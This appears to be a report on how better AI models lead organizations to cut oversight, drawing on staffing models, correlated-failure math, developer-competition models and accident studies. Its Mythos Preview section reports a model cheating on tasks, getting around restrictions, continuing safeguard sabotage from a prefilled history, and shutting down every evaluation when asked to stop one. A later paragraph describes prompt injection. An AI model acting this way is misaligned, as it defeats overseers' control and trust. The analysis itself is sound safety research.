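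That reaction to greater danger is closer to the case in which model quality and oversight are complements. Suppose the new model is good enough for the company to let it act alone, and each escaped error now does ten times as much damage. The company should then hire 9.2 reviewers, more than it had with the old model. The 20 errors that escape cost the same $200,000 as before. If the damage per error grew by a smaller factor than the error rate fell, the company would need fewer reviewers than with the old model.

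The table compares these cases, all of which use the new model with its 2% error rate. With the old model, the company had 7.8 reviewers and 200 escaped errors.

| Change | Reviewers | Escaped errors | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 200 | $200,000 |
| Manager believes errors are 1% | 3.2 | 400 | $400,000 |
| Company bears a quarter of the loss | 1.8 | 800 | $800,000 |
| Careful review costs twice as much | 3.2 | 400 | $400,000 |
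| Flags double reviewers' effectiveness | 3.0 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Same, but flags miss 10% of errors | 2.9 | 300 | $300,000 |
| Each error does ten times the damage | 9.2 | 20 | $200,000 |

### Layers that fail together

A manager may feel safe cutting reviewers because other checks remain, such as a second AI model. But multiplying the checks' failure rates overstates the protection if they tend to fail on the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single layer, if the failures always coincide.

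Even a small overlap in failures removes most of the apparent protection of multiple layers. Safety engineers call the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause the *beta factor*. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures are common to all ten, the layers fail together at least 1% of the time. That is a hundred million times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

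Radpour's estimate that only 6% of hazards would get past both a person and an AI also depends on their errors being independent. He argues that the AI's failures will be mostly unrelated to human lapses when it serves as a separate check, since software doesn't get tired. He considers correlated errors the most dangerous case, for example when people defer to an AI that is wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

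*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With Radpour's miss rates of 20% for the person and 30% for the AI, and a correlation of 0.25 between their misses, 10.6% of hazards get past both checks, compared with 6% if the misses were independent. That share could reach at most 20%, if the AI missed everything the person did. The 0.25 correlation comes from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of pairs of AI models, so it only illustrates what might happen with a person and an AI.

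Correlation between the checks' misses matters more as the checks get better. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors and later improve to 1%. If their misses were independent, joint misses would fall a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.25, they fall only from 3.25% to about 0.26%, a factor of less than 13. An organization that multiplied the new miss rates would underestimate joint misses by a factor of about 26, and might dismiss reviewers as a result.

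People who work independently can still make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) accepts that this applies to people too, but argues that human and AI failures should differ because people and models learn in different ways. It concludes that organizations have to measure whether a particular reviewer is independent of a particular model, and that the way they organize the review can easily destroy that independence.

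Replacing a human reviewer with a second model may remove more protection than the model's accuracy suggests. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Upgrading both the working model and its AI checker could make each more accurate but their remaining mistakes more alike.

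Choosing a checker from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on fixed claims, reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the judgments were read another way. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as their diversity. The study did not test models reviewing each other's work, where their errors might be more correlated.

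Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models consistently choose the false claim, so a good score doesn't prove that their errors are independent.

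People can also become more likely to miss what the AI misses if they see its output first. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models an engineer who finds 85% of a system's hazards alone and an AI that finds 65%. If their misses were independent, together they would find about 95%. But an engineer who starts from the AI's list may spend most of the time checking it, think less about other kinds of hazards, and doubt any finding the AI didn't make. With Siddique's assumed values for these effects and a 40% cut in review time, the pair finds only 68%, less than the engineer alone. If the engineer makes a list first and the AI then looks for gaps, they find 90%.

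Siddique chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in real safety work. But the calculation suggests how a bad process could encourage budget cuts. Once the engineer is mostly confirming the AI's list, the 40% cut in time lowers the share of hazards found by only two percentage points, from 70% to 68%. A manager who sees so little change could reasonably conclude that the time was wasted and cut it again, although the same hours would have been much more useful with a different process. Siddique calls this a "time compression ratchet".

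### What organizations do, and the cost of rebuilding a team

Theory about oversight budgets is much further developed than the evidence. To test the staffing model, researchers would need a company's error rate, number of reviewers and number of missed errors before and after an AI upgrade. Meta's plan to use fewer outside moderators fits the model's prediction, but its published figures don't show how it chose the size of the teams. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on each application when they had a better AI, which is evidence about individual effort, not about how many reviewers a company employs.

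Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by the software company WalkMe, in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done tasks by hand in the previous month, and another 33% had not used AI at all. They also cite a separate survey in which 62% of employees considered AI significantly overhyped. These answers suggest that many workers underestimate AI or find it unhelpful, so overestimation is not universal. But the managers who set review budgets may see the model differently from the people who use it.

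Qi and Wang also describe how the payments company Klarna publicized a chatbot that could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, then moved to bring human workers back. The case concerns customer service rather than error checking, and it doesn't show what the reversal cost, but it illustrates a problem that the staffing model leaves out. In that model, a company can change its number of reviewers instantly and for free, but a real company that regrets a cut has to recruit and train people while errors continue to go uncaught.

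Suppose the company with 7.8 reviewers doesn't know whether the new model's error rate on the company's work is 2% or still 10%, but will find out in six months. If the rate is 2%, waiting until then to cut to 4.6 reviewers forgoes about $81,000 in savings. If the rate is 10%, cutting immediately costs about $239,000 over the same period, because the damage from extra errors exceeds the wages saved. On these figures alone, the company should wait if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance of the higher rate.

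If a dismissed review team would be expensive or slow to rebuild, waiting is worthwhile at lower levels of doubt, because a company that waits can still cut the team later. In a hypothetical case where recruiting and training a reviewer costs $50,000, the threshold falls to about 17%, and if new reviewers also take six months to become effective, it falls to about 11%. Screening programs that consider replacing one of the two doctors who read each scan face the same problem, since training a new reader can take years.

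The dismissed reviewers may also have been the company's main source of information about the error rate. A smaller team finds fewer mistakes whether or not the model has improved, so the company could take longer than six months to learn that it needs the reviewers back.

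## Using better models for riskier work

A company can lose the safety gain from a better model by giving the model riskier work, even if it keeps all its reviewers. It may let the model act without approval, open it to more users or set it harder tasks. This response is closest to Peltzman's original argument, in which the driver of a safer car drives faster. The company benefits beyond lower wage bills, because the model now does work that nobody would have trusted it with before.

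### How much capability a developer chooses

Trammell's 2024 essay *Notes on risk compensation* works out this response for a single AI developer. A deployed system either causes a catastrophe, which has a value of 0, or turns out to be safe, which is worth *C* + *k* to the developer. *k* is the value of life without the system, and *C* is the extra value that comes from making the system more capable or deploying it more widely. The most capable system that carries no risk has *C* = 0. The probability of avoiding catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is exp(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is the amount of safety work other people have done.

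The developer takes *S* as given and chooses *C* to maximize

(*C* + *k*) × exp(−*C*/*S*)

As capability increases, the first factor rises at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and the second falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer does best where these rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*, which gives a survival of exp(*k*/*S* − 1). If *S* is smaller than *k*, the best choice is *C* = 0.

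If *k* is zero, the chance of survival is always exp(−1), or about 37%. When the safety work doubles, the developer doubles *C*, so the offset is 100%. If *k* is positive, meaning life without the system is better than a catastrophe, extra safety work makes a catastrophe *more* likely once *S* exceeds *k*. The table shows this for *k* = 1.

| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen *C* | Survival | Survival if *C* had not changed from the row above | Developer's expected payoff |
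|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 100% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% | 1.89 |

In the first row, the system is so dangerous that the developer takes no risk with it, so nobody is harmed. Safety work makes the risk worth taking. Taking it is rational for the developer, whose expected payoff nearly doubles, but anyone who cares only about survival is worse off.

Trammell explains the result in terms of prices. Doubling *S* allows twice the capability at the same risk, so it works like a discount on capability. People who get a discount on one thing don't necessarily buy more of another. The result can also hold without the exponential formula. If survival were 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* were zero, the developer would always choose a survival rate of two-thirds. But the result requires safety work to help more capable systems at least as much as less capable ones. If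 safety work mainly protects a system that the developer was going to deploy anyway, the developer has less reason to move to a riskier one.

A mistaken belief can make things worse. If the developer thinks other people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. In the last row of the table, *C* would be 7 instead of 3, and survival would fall from 47% to 17%.

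### When extra capability stops being useful

The developer in this model can always gain by making the system more capable. If capability above some ceiling were useless, the developer would stop there, and further safety work would raise survival. Suppose *k* is 1 and the ceiling is 3, which the developer reaches when *S* is 4. Survival is then 69% at *S* = 8 and 90% at *S* = 30, compared with 42% and 38% without a ceiling. With the ceiling, survival falls as safety work begins and rises after the developer reaches the ceiling.

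Trammell uses commercial aviation as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. But airlines can keep adding flights, so total crashes can grow even as each flight gets safer. Similarly, an AI system that already issues refunds without approval can't become more independent on a single refund, but the company can still let it issue more refunds or larger ones.

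One reader of the essay objected that AI developers were not showing "meaningful restraint". If a company would release its strongest system regardless, making that system safer can't lead it to release a stronger one. Trammell largely agreed about AI in 2024, but thought that developers might hold back more once systems offered greater benefits and posed greater dangers, and that safety work would then lead to more compensation. He took no firm view on how large the effect would be for AI, but expected it usually to be partial, one reason being that developers take time to respond.

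### Competing developers

Competition gives a developer another reason to use a safety gain to build more capable systems. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled this in a 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager on an interactive version. Each company in the model trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets every company build systems as strong as before with less risk, but it also lets them build stronger systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit.

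In a simpler example, two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 2, and each values life without the prize at 1. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, and the probability of survival is exp(−(*C*₁ + *C*₂)/*S*), where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are their capabilities and *S* is the amount of safety work. Each does best by choosing a capability of *S*/4 when the other does the same, so survival is exp(−½), or 61%, whatever the value of *S*. If *S* doubled and neither developer responded, survival would rise to 78%. Instead, both double their capability, so survival stays at 61% and each still has an even chance of winning.

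A lone developer could win this prize with almost no capability, and so with almost no risk. If the two rivals agreed to halve their capability, their chances of winning would stay the same and survival would rise to 78% without any new safety work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) therefore cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because coordination, liability and the benefits of having a reliable system can change the outcome.

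In Trager and colleagues' work, compensation also weakens when more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at that limit, in which case a safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that have been limiting performance for safety's sake can respond to a small safety improvement by raising performance, and total safety may rise only after a much larger improvement. So a safety technique may do the most good at the least careful companies, if they adopt it. If the technique also helps researchers raise the performance limit, some compensation returns.

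Trammell and Modeling Cooperation disagree about how often safety work makes things worse overall. Trammell expects developers to more than offset the safety gain whenever they are far below the ceiling and prefer life without the system to a catastrophe. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because in their model it requires both a particular rule for who wins and an improvement that works equally well at every level of performance. They disagree partly about whether real safety techniques keep working as systems become more capable, which can't be settled mathematically.

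*Representation Engineering* (2023), a safety paper on reading and steering what happens inside a model, mentions that its methods might make people less worried about deceptive AI and so encourage companies or countries to race harder. This is a conjecture, and the paper gives no evidence of how large the effect might be.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic described something close to this response in its own organization. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, calls the model the company's best-aligned yet on almost every measure. A model is *aligned* to the extent that it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also believed that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

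Anthropic compares the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the expert for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. The company then gives three reasons why the risk grew:

- A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves.
- It often works in ways that an ordinary user finds harder to follow, so casual oversight catches less.
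- People can usefully give it more independence and more powerful tools, which gives them an incentive "to oversee them less closely".

Only the third reason is risk compensation, because the others don't depend on people changing their behavior. A stronger model would be more dangerous even if everyone used it as they had used the old one, and a reviewer may miss more of its errors while trying just as hard.

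Anthropic reports doing this itself. It says the model was more reliable and better aligned than its predecessors in early internal use, and "accordingly" staff used it widely, often with more powerful access and less frequent human interaction than earlier models had. The company doesn't give figures for how much less often people stepped in.

Much of the evidence that the model behaved better comes from measurement. In Anthropic's tests, people trying to misuse it succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, and deceptive behavior fell by more than half. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card, reports that the rate of cheating on computer desktop tasks after instructions not to cheat fell from 31.6% to 3.8%. But in one external test, when testers gave the model a history in which it had already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models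 to continue.

Anthropic also counted failures in real use. Automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. There were a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked it to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down every similar evaluation anyone was running, despite warnings to be careful.

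The claim that total risk went up is Anthropic's judgment. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", without giving a number for either level of risk. The claim is plausible because, by the break-even formula, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% would cancel the gain from halving the rate of harmful actions, even if the model did no extra or riskier work. Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to do this calculation for Mythos Preview.

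Oversight also involves more than human interaction. Anthropic's risk update reports better monitoring than the company had for Opus 4.6, so software may have caught some of what people no longer looked for. But that monitoring mostly reviewed actions after they happened, which helps less when a single action can do lasting damage.

The tests before deployment were a weak basis for reducing vigilance. Anthropic held back the first usable version for 24 hours while a team examined it, but that review missed the most worrying behaviors, which appeared only when staff used the model for long tasks on networked computers. A company that gives a model more independence because of its test scores may therefore be using it in conditions that the tests failed to reproduce.

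Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, call the guide comparison faulty. They argue that climbers choose their mountain, whereas most people are more like passengers on a plane in which AI is the engine. The guide comparison does leave out that the people at risk may have had no say in the route and may get little from the trip. But this doesn't refute the point that skill can lead to greater danger, since a better engine can also encourage longer flights.

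### Wider access and second thoughts

Despite the improvement, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills and offered it only to selected partners for cyber defense. Trammell's critic had found this kind of restraint missing in 2024. Because access is now restricted, better safeguards could lead to wider access.

Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that in the next version, Fable was the same model as Mythos with automatic filters added. Fable 5.1 was the most capable model open to the public when it came out. The filters let many more people use a powerful model. Whether that raised total risk depends on how much misuse the filters stop and what users would otherwise have done. The underlying model's alignment had not improved since Mythos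 Preview, as Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did slightly worse in its behavioral tests.

Anthropic also tightened its controls in response to bad news. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and had no plan to release a stronger internal model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and extended monitoring to most other internal use of its AI agents. The lack of a release plan is weaker evidence of caution because, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out, the model may simply specialize in internal tasks.

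These reactions fit the theory, which predicts that people take more care when a system seems more dangerous. But Anthropic learned of the danger partly from things going wrong, which is a damaging way to find out that it had given its models too much freedom.

### When more total risk is worth accepting

An increase in total risk can be worth accepting. Planes kill more people now than they did in the Wright brothers' day, but few people would give up flying to reverse that. Whether the added risk is acceptable depends on whether the new uses bring more benefit than harm, and whether the organization could get the same benefit more safely.

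In the earlier example, a company went from 10,000 checked decisions a month to 30,000 unchecked ones with a 2% error rate, and escaped errors rose from 200 to 600. If each of the 20,000 extra decisions is worth $5, the company gains $100,000 a month, which outweighs the 400 extra errors as long as each costs less than $250. If people used to make those 20,000 decisions by hand and got 3% wrong, the change removes 600 human errors, and total errors fall from 800 to 600.

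But this comparison combines two changes that the company could make separately. If it tripled the volume and still caught 80% of errors, only 120 would escape. Dropping the checks therefore lets through 480 more errors, which cost $48,000 at $100 each. If the checks cost less than that, the company should keep them and still expand the model's work. The benefits of wider use justify weaker checking only where checking would prevent the wider use, for example because it takes too long.

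The extra decisions can also be profitable overall while some of them lose money. Suppose half are small refunds, where an error costs $20, and half are account closures, where an error costs $400. With no checking, each group contains 200 errors and brings in $50,000. Errors cost $4,000 on the refunds and $80,000 on the closures. The two groups together still make a profit of $16,000, but the closures lose $30,000, so the company would do better to automate only the refunds or to keep a person on the closures.

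The calculation changes again when other people bear the harm. In Trammell's example with *S* = 4, the developer is better off taking a 53% chance of catastrophe. An outsider who also values life without the system at 1, but receives only a fraction of the extra benefit *C*, is better off only if that fraction is above about 37%. An article from the Cato Institute argues that a risk doesn't by itself justify health and safety regulation, because workers who know that a job is dangerous can demand higher pay. The case for intervening is stronger where people misjudge the risk or where market prices leave it out. Someone who loses an account to a platform's AI has usually had no chance to demand compensation for that risk.

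Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's benefits, especially for cyber defense, justified risks that seemed manageable. It did not estimate those benefits, and it had a commercial interest in the decision. It also urged partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that was hard to reverse. That limit makes sense, because averaging gains against losses works only if the organization and everyone affected can recover from a bad result.

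How an organization sets its limits also determines how much of a safety gain it keeps. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that some developers may choose safety measures by a fixed rule instead of weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. In Trammell's formula, a developer that always accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe will double its capability whenever safety work doubles, which offsets the entire gain. A developer that keeps capability fixed will cut the risk to about 5%. One that raises capability by half will cut it to 7.6%, getting a more useful system while keeping part of the safety improvement.

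## How checking procedures erode over months of trouble-free operation

A written rule for how much checking a task needs protects an organization only while people follow it. After months without an accident, they may accept problems that once worried them, or skip steps that never seem to find anything. Accident researchers have four main explanations of how this happens, drawn from work on spaceflight, the military, industry and aviation. The explanations differ on who acts, what changes and why so few people notice.

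### Normalization of deviance at NASA

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After several flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the rings, but NASA kept flying. In January 1986 a seal failed during the launch of Challenger, and all seven astronauts died.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan writes that the engineers and managers who approved the space shuttle launches knew about the O-ring erosion and believed they had followed the rules. Their idea of acceptable damage had changed. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak, because they came from unusual circumstances that nobody expected to recur. Eventually the damage became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. One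 repair, an extra sealant of heat-resistant putty, seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

NASA's formal review before each flight was supposed to challenge such judgments. But the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information, so they approved what the teams had already accepted. The internal safety office relied on NASA for its money and authority, and lost staff as the number of flights rose. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, because the way NASA was organized obscured how serious the erosion was, even though nobody hid it.

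In 2003 insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights too, and NASA had come to accept it in much the same way. Some of the reforms that followed Challenger had never taken full effect, and others had been undone, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. NASA still stopped flights for problems it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, and was careless only about problems it no longer classified as dangerous.

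### Practical drift over Iraq

In practical drift, everyday work moves away from an official standard that stays the same, whereas at NASA the standard itself changed. The term comes from *Friendly Fire*, in which US Army officer Scott Snook sought to explain why two US fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on April 14, 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the crews were experienced, and a radar plane was controlling both flights.

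Written orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any allied aircraft entered. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*, the Black Hawk helicopters had an official exception because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency, supposedly as a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Even on the same frequency, the two crews could not have talked, because the fighter pilots' orders did not list Black Hawks among the aircraft that required them to switch off anti-jamming mode. Briefings had also simplified the rules for opening fire.

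Each of these adjustments suited the group that made it. In Snook's account, local habits like these do little harm while groups work separately, so nobody has a reason to compare them. They become dangerous when the groups suddenly have to coordinate and each assumes the others are following the written rules. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them. They asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but got new radios only after the shootdown.

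Drift explains only part of this accident. The exception for the helicopters was official, and the lead fighter pilot fired without waiting for the approval the rules required. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes, and Leveson and colleagues point out that published accounts explain them in quite different ways. With so many mistakes to choose from, an analyst can find support for several theories.

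### Pressure toward the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) expected drift in any competitive organization, even one without NASA's culture or the separation between units seen over Iraq. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and managers press for cheaper ones. People discover shortcuts through day-to-day variation in their work, and both pressures encourage them to keep using them. Normal work therefore moves toward the limit of what is safe unless something counteracts these pressures. Once it is close enough to that limit, an ordinary variation in one person's behavior can cause an accident.

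Erosion is harder to notice when there are several safeguards. Suppose a model makes 200 errors a month and three independent checks each stop 80% of the errors that reach them, so fewer than two escape. If one team stops checking, eight escape, and the team may reasonably feel that its work adds little. If a second team reasons the same way, 40 escape, and if the third does too, all 200 do. The risk of one team cutting back depends on how much the others are still checking, which it may not know.

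Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping business had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each to save time or money, and none of them saw how the decisions combined. He argued that preventing the final mistake would probably only have delayed the accident until something else set it off. He also expected people to use up any extra safety margin, as drivers may with better brakes. Safety campaigns can counter this, but only while they continue.

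The safety researcher René Amalberti argues in *Navigating Safety* (2013) that a very safe system can weaken even when people follow every rule. Managers and regulators respond to the remaining accidents by adding rules and standardizing the work. In his account, confidence in the system grows, and then its defenses erode, its tolerances widen, and its operators lose the expertise to handle difficult situations. Routine work goes so well that it gives no warning of the decline. The account probably fits few AI deployments so far, because Amalberti has in mind systems like commercial aviation, which are far more reliable than a model that is wrong 2% of the time.

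| Account | Who acts | What changes | Why few people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Engineers and managers in official reviews | The standard for acceptable risk | Each safe result seems to confirm the last decision |
| Practical drift | Separate groups adapting their own routines | Everyday practice, but not the written rules | The groups rarely have to rely on each other's procedures |
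| Pressure toward the boundary | Everyone who saves effort or money | The gap between normal work and the unsafe limit | Other safeguards hide each lapse |
| Very safe systems | Managers and regulators who add rules, and operators who rely on them | The ability to handle surprises | Routine work keeps going well |

These differences affect whether an audit can detect erosion. An audit that compares practice with the written rules should find practical drift. It could miss normalization of deviance, because departures from the original standard may have been formally approved, as NASA's were. Amalberti's very safe system might get an excellent score on the same audit shortly before an accident.

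### Near misses that look like successes

All four accounts assume that people are too reassured when no harm occurs. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had rushed a spacecraft project and skipped some checks. In one version the mission succeeded. In another a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third the same flaw destroyed the mission. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower after the failure, although the manager's decisions were identical in all three versions.

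In another of their experiments, people decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through similar storms undamaged were more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same information about the odds of damage. Later work with Matthew Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

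These were short exercises about single decisions, so they can't show how a team's habits change over a year. But they suggest how an incident log could be misleading. If an AI agent deletes the wrong folder and someone happens to have a backup, the log may record no loss. Even if each such mistake has a 10% chance of causing real damage, there is a 59% chance that five in a row will cause none.

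### From full review to exception reports

An AI deployment could go through the same process in stages. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 2% of them wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the decisions they read, and the software flags 60% of the wrong decisions as doubtful.

| Stage | What people check | Errors caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every output | 160 | 40 |
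| Flagged cases | Outputs that the software marks as doubtful | 96 | 104 |
| Spot checks | A random quarter of outputs | 40 | 160 |
| Exception reports | Only cases that someone complains about afterwards | 0 | 200 |

Checking could erode in a different way at each step. Staff at a monthly meeting notice that the unflagged outputs rarely contain anything serious and declare them safe to skip, much as NASA accepted eroded O-rings. Then a busy team starts reading only one flagged output in four, though the written procedure still requires it to read them all. The legal department relies on that procedure and doesn't hear about the change. Finally, reviewers find so little in spot checks that both they and their managers have reasons to let the checks lapse. A year later, few people remember how to do a full review.

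Suppose one escaped error in 1,000 does enough damage to worry senior managers. If the company spends three months reviewing flagged cases and three more on spot checks, about 790 errors escape. There is a 45% chance that none of them is serious, in which case the company moves to exception reports with no serious errors on record.

With an older model that got 10% of decisions wrong, about 3,960 errors would have gone uncaught in those six months, and the chance of seeing nothing serious would have been 2%. The company is therefore more than 20 times as likely to reach the last stage without an alarm if it uses the better model. At that stage the offset is 100%, as in the earlier example of a company that stopped checking.

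### Why a clean record can mislead

An AI agent that fails on 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. So 1,000 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean about 300 failures in the next 100,000 runs. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of clean runs, so an organization that needs a rate below 0.01% would have to observe about 30,000 of them.

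NASA had even less evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger was lost, and Vaughan says this record strengthened NASA leaders' belief that the shuttle was ready for routine use. By the same calculation, 24 successes are consistent with losing up to 12% of flights.

The calculation assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, so the count of failure-free runs has to start again with a new model version or a new kind of task. It also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. If the company's checks catch only 20% of failures, 1,000 runs with no reported failure are consistent with a true failure rate of 1.5%, or 1,500 failures in 100,000 runs.

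Reported errors can also fall because people catch a smaller share of the model's errors. If a model makes 200 errors a month and the catch rate drops from 80% to 20%, as in the change from full review to spot checks above, reported errors fall from 160 to 40 while escaped errors rise from 40 to 160. On a manager's chart of reported errors, this looks as if the model now makes a quarter as many errors. The manager may then cut checking further, as in the earlier staffing example, where the manager counted only the errors that reviewers caught.

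To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to look carefully at outputs that have already passed. If the model had improved, it would make 50 errors and reviewers would catch 40, leaving 10 among about 9,960 accepted outputs. A thorough audit of 1,000 of those outputs would then find about one error. If the checking had weakened instead, the same audit would find about 16.

### The argument about AI

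*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 Embrace The Red essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, applies Vaughan's idea to language models. Rehberger uses it to describe a gradual, systemic over-reliance on their output, especially when they act as agents. He argues that a language model is an unreliable and untrusted part of any system, and that the industry is getting used to warning signs as NASA did.

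Rehberger defines normalization of deviance more loosely than Vaughan does. NASA had a standard for its O-rings and came to accept departures from it, but many companies have never decided how much checking an AI agent needs. These companies may be relying on their agents too much without having normalized any deviance. A company with no standard has to set one before it can tell whether people are drifting away from it.

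The possibility of attacks makes a clean record even less reassuring. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it will follow them. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a comment on Rehberger's essay, asked whether anyone would care about this weakness without headline cases of real economic harm. Ordinary errors arrive at a fairly steady rate, so a long clean record is some evidence about future errors. But an attacker can wait until the model has access to something worth stealing, so a thousand runs without incident are only weak evidence that an attack won't happen then. Anthropic tightened its controls after security incidents in 2026, which fits Willison's worry that companies respond mainly to visible trouble.

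Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a high AUC describes one component, whereas safety also depends on the people, incentives and procedures around it. The AUC is a common score for how well a model distinguishes one kind of case from another. They link drift toward failure to how little organizations value maintenance, which includes following procedures even when they seem unnecessary. They also object to putting a "human in the loop" who has too little information or control to prevent a failure but takes the blame for it.

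An organization can weaken a check while still performing it. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates could seriously damage the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. A company could similarly weaken its checks on an AI model by raising the threshold for flagging an output whenever reviewers have too many flags to read.

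Most of the paper's evidence about organizations comes from outside AI. The AI deployment it documents with a lapse in checking is Uber's fleet of self-driving test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in 2018 when its human monitor didn't intervene. For office work, the nearest example is Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview, but the company doesn't say whether anyone departed from a written rule. A convincing test of drift would need months of review logs and the error rate over the same period. Without them, the case that AI deployments drift rests mainly on the older accidents and a plausible mechanism.

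The problem may be harder when agents from different companies work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between such agents can cause failures that no single company's controls can address. The Black Hawk case suggests one way this could happen. If a supplier stops checking its agent's invoices by hand, a customer whose agent accepts those invoices may not find out that the checks have stopped.

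### Drift or sensible adaptation?

Investigators can easily diagnose drift after an accident because they know which departure mattered and can trace it back through years of decisions that seemed reasonable at the time. They rarely examine organizations that made similar decisions and had no accident. In the staged example, if 100 identical companies weakened their checks in the same way, about 55 would have a serious incident within six months and look negligent, while the other 45 would look efficient.

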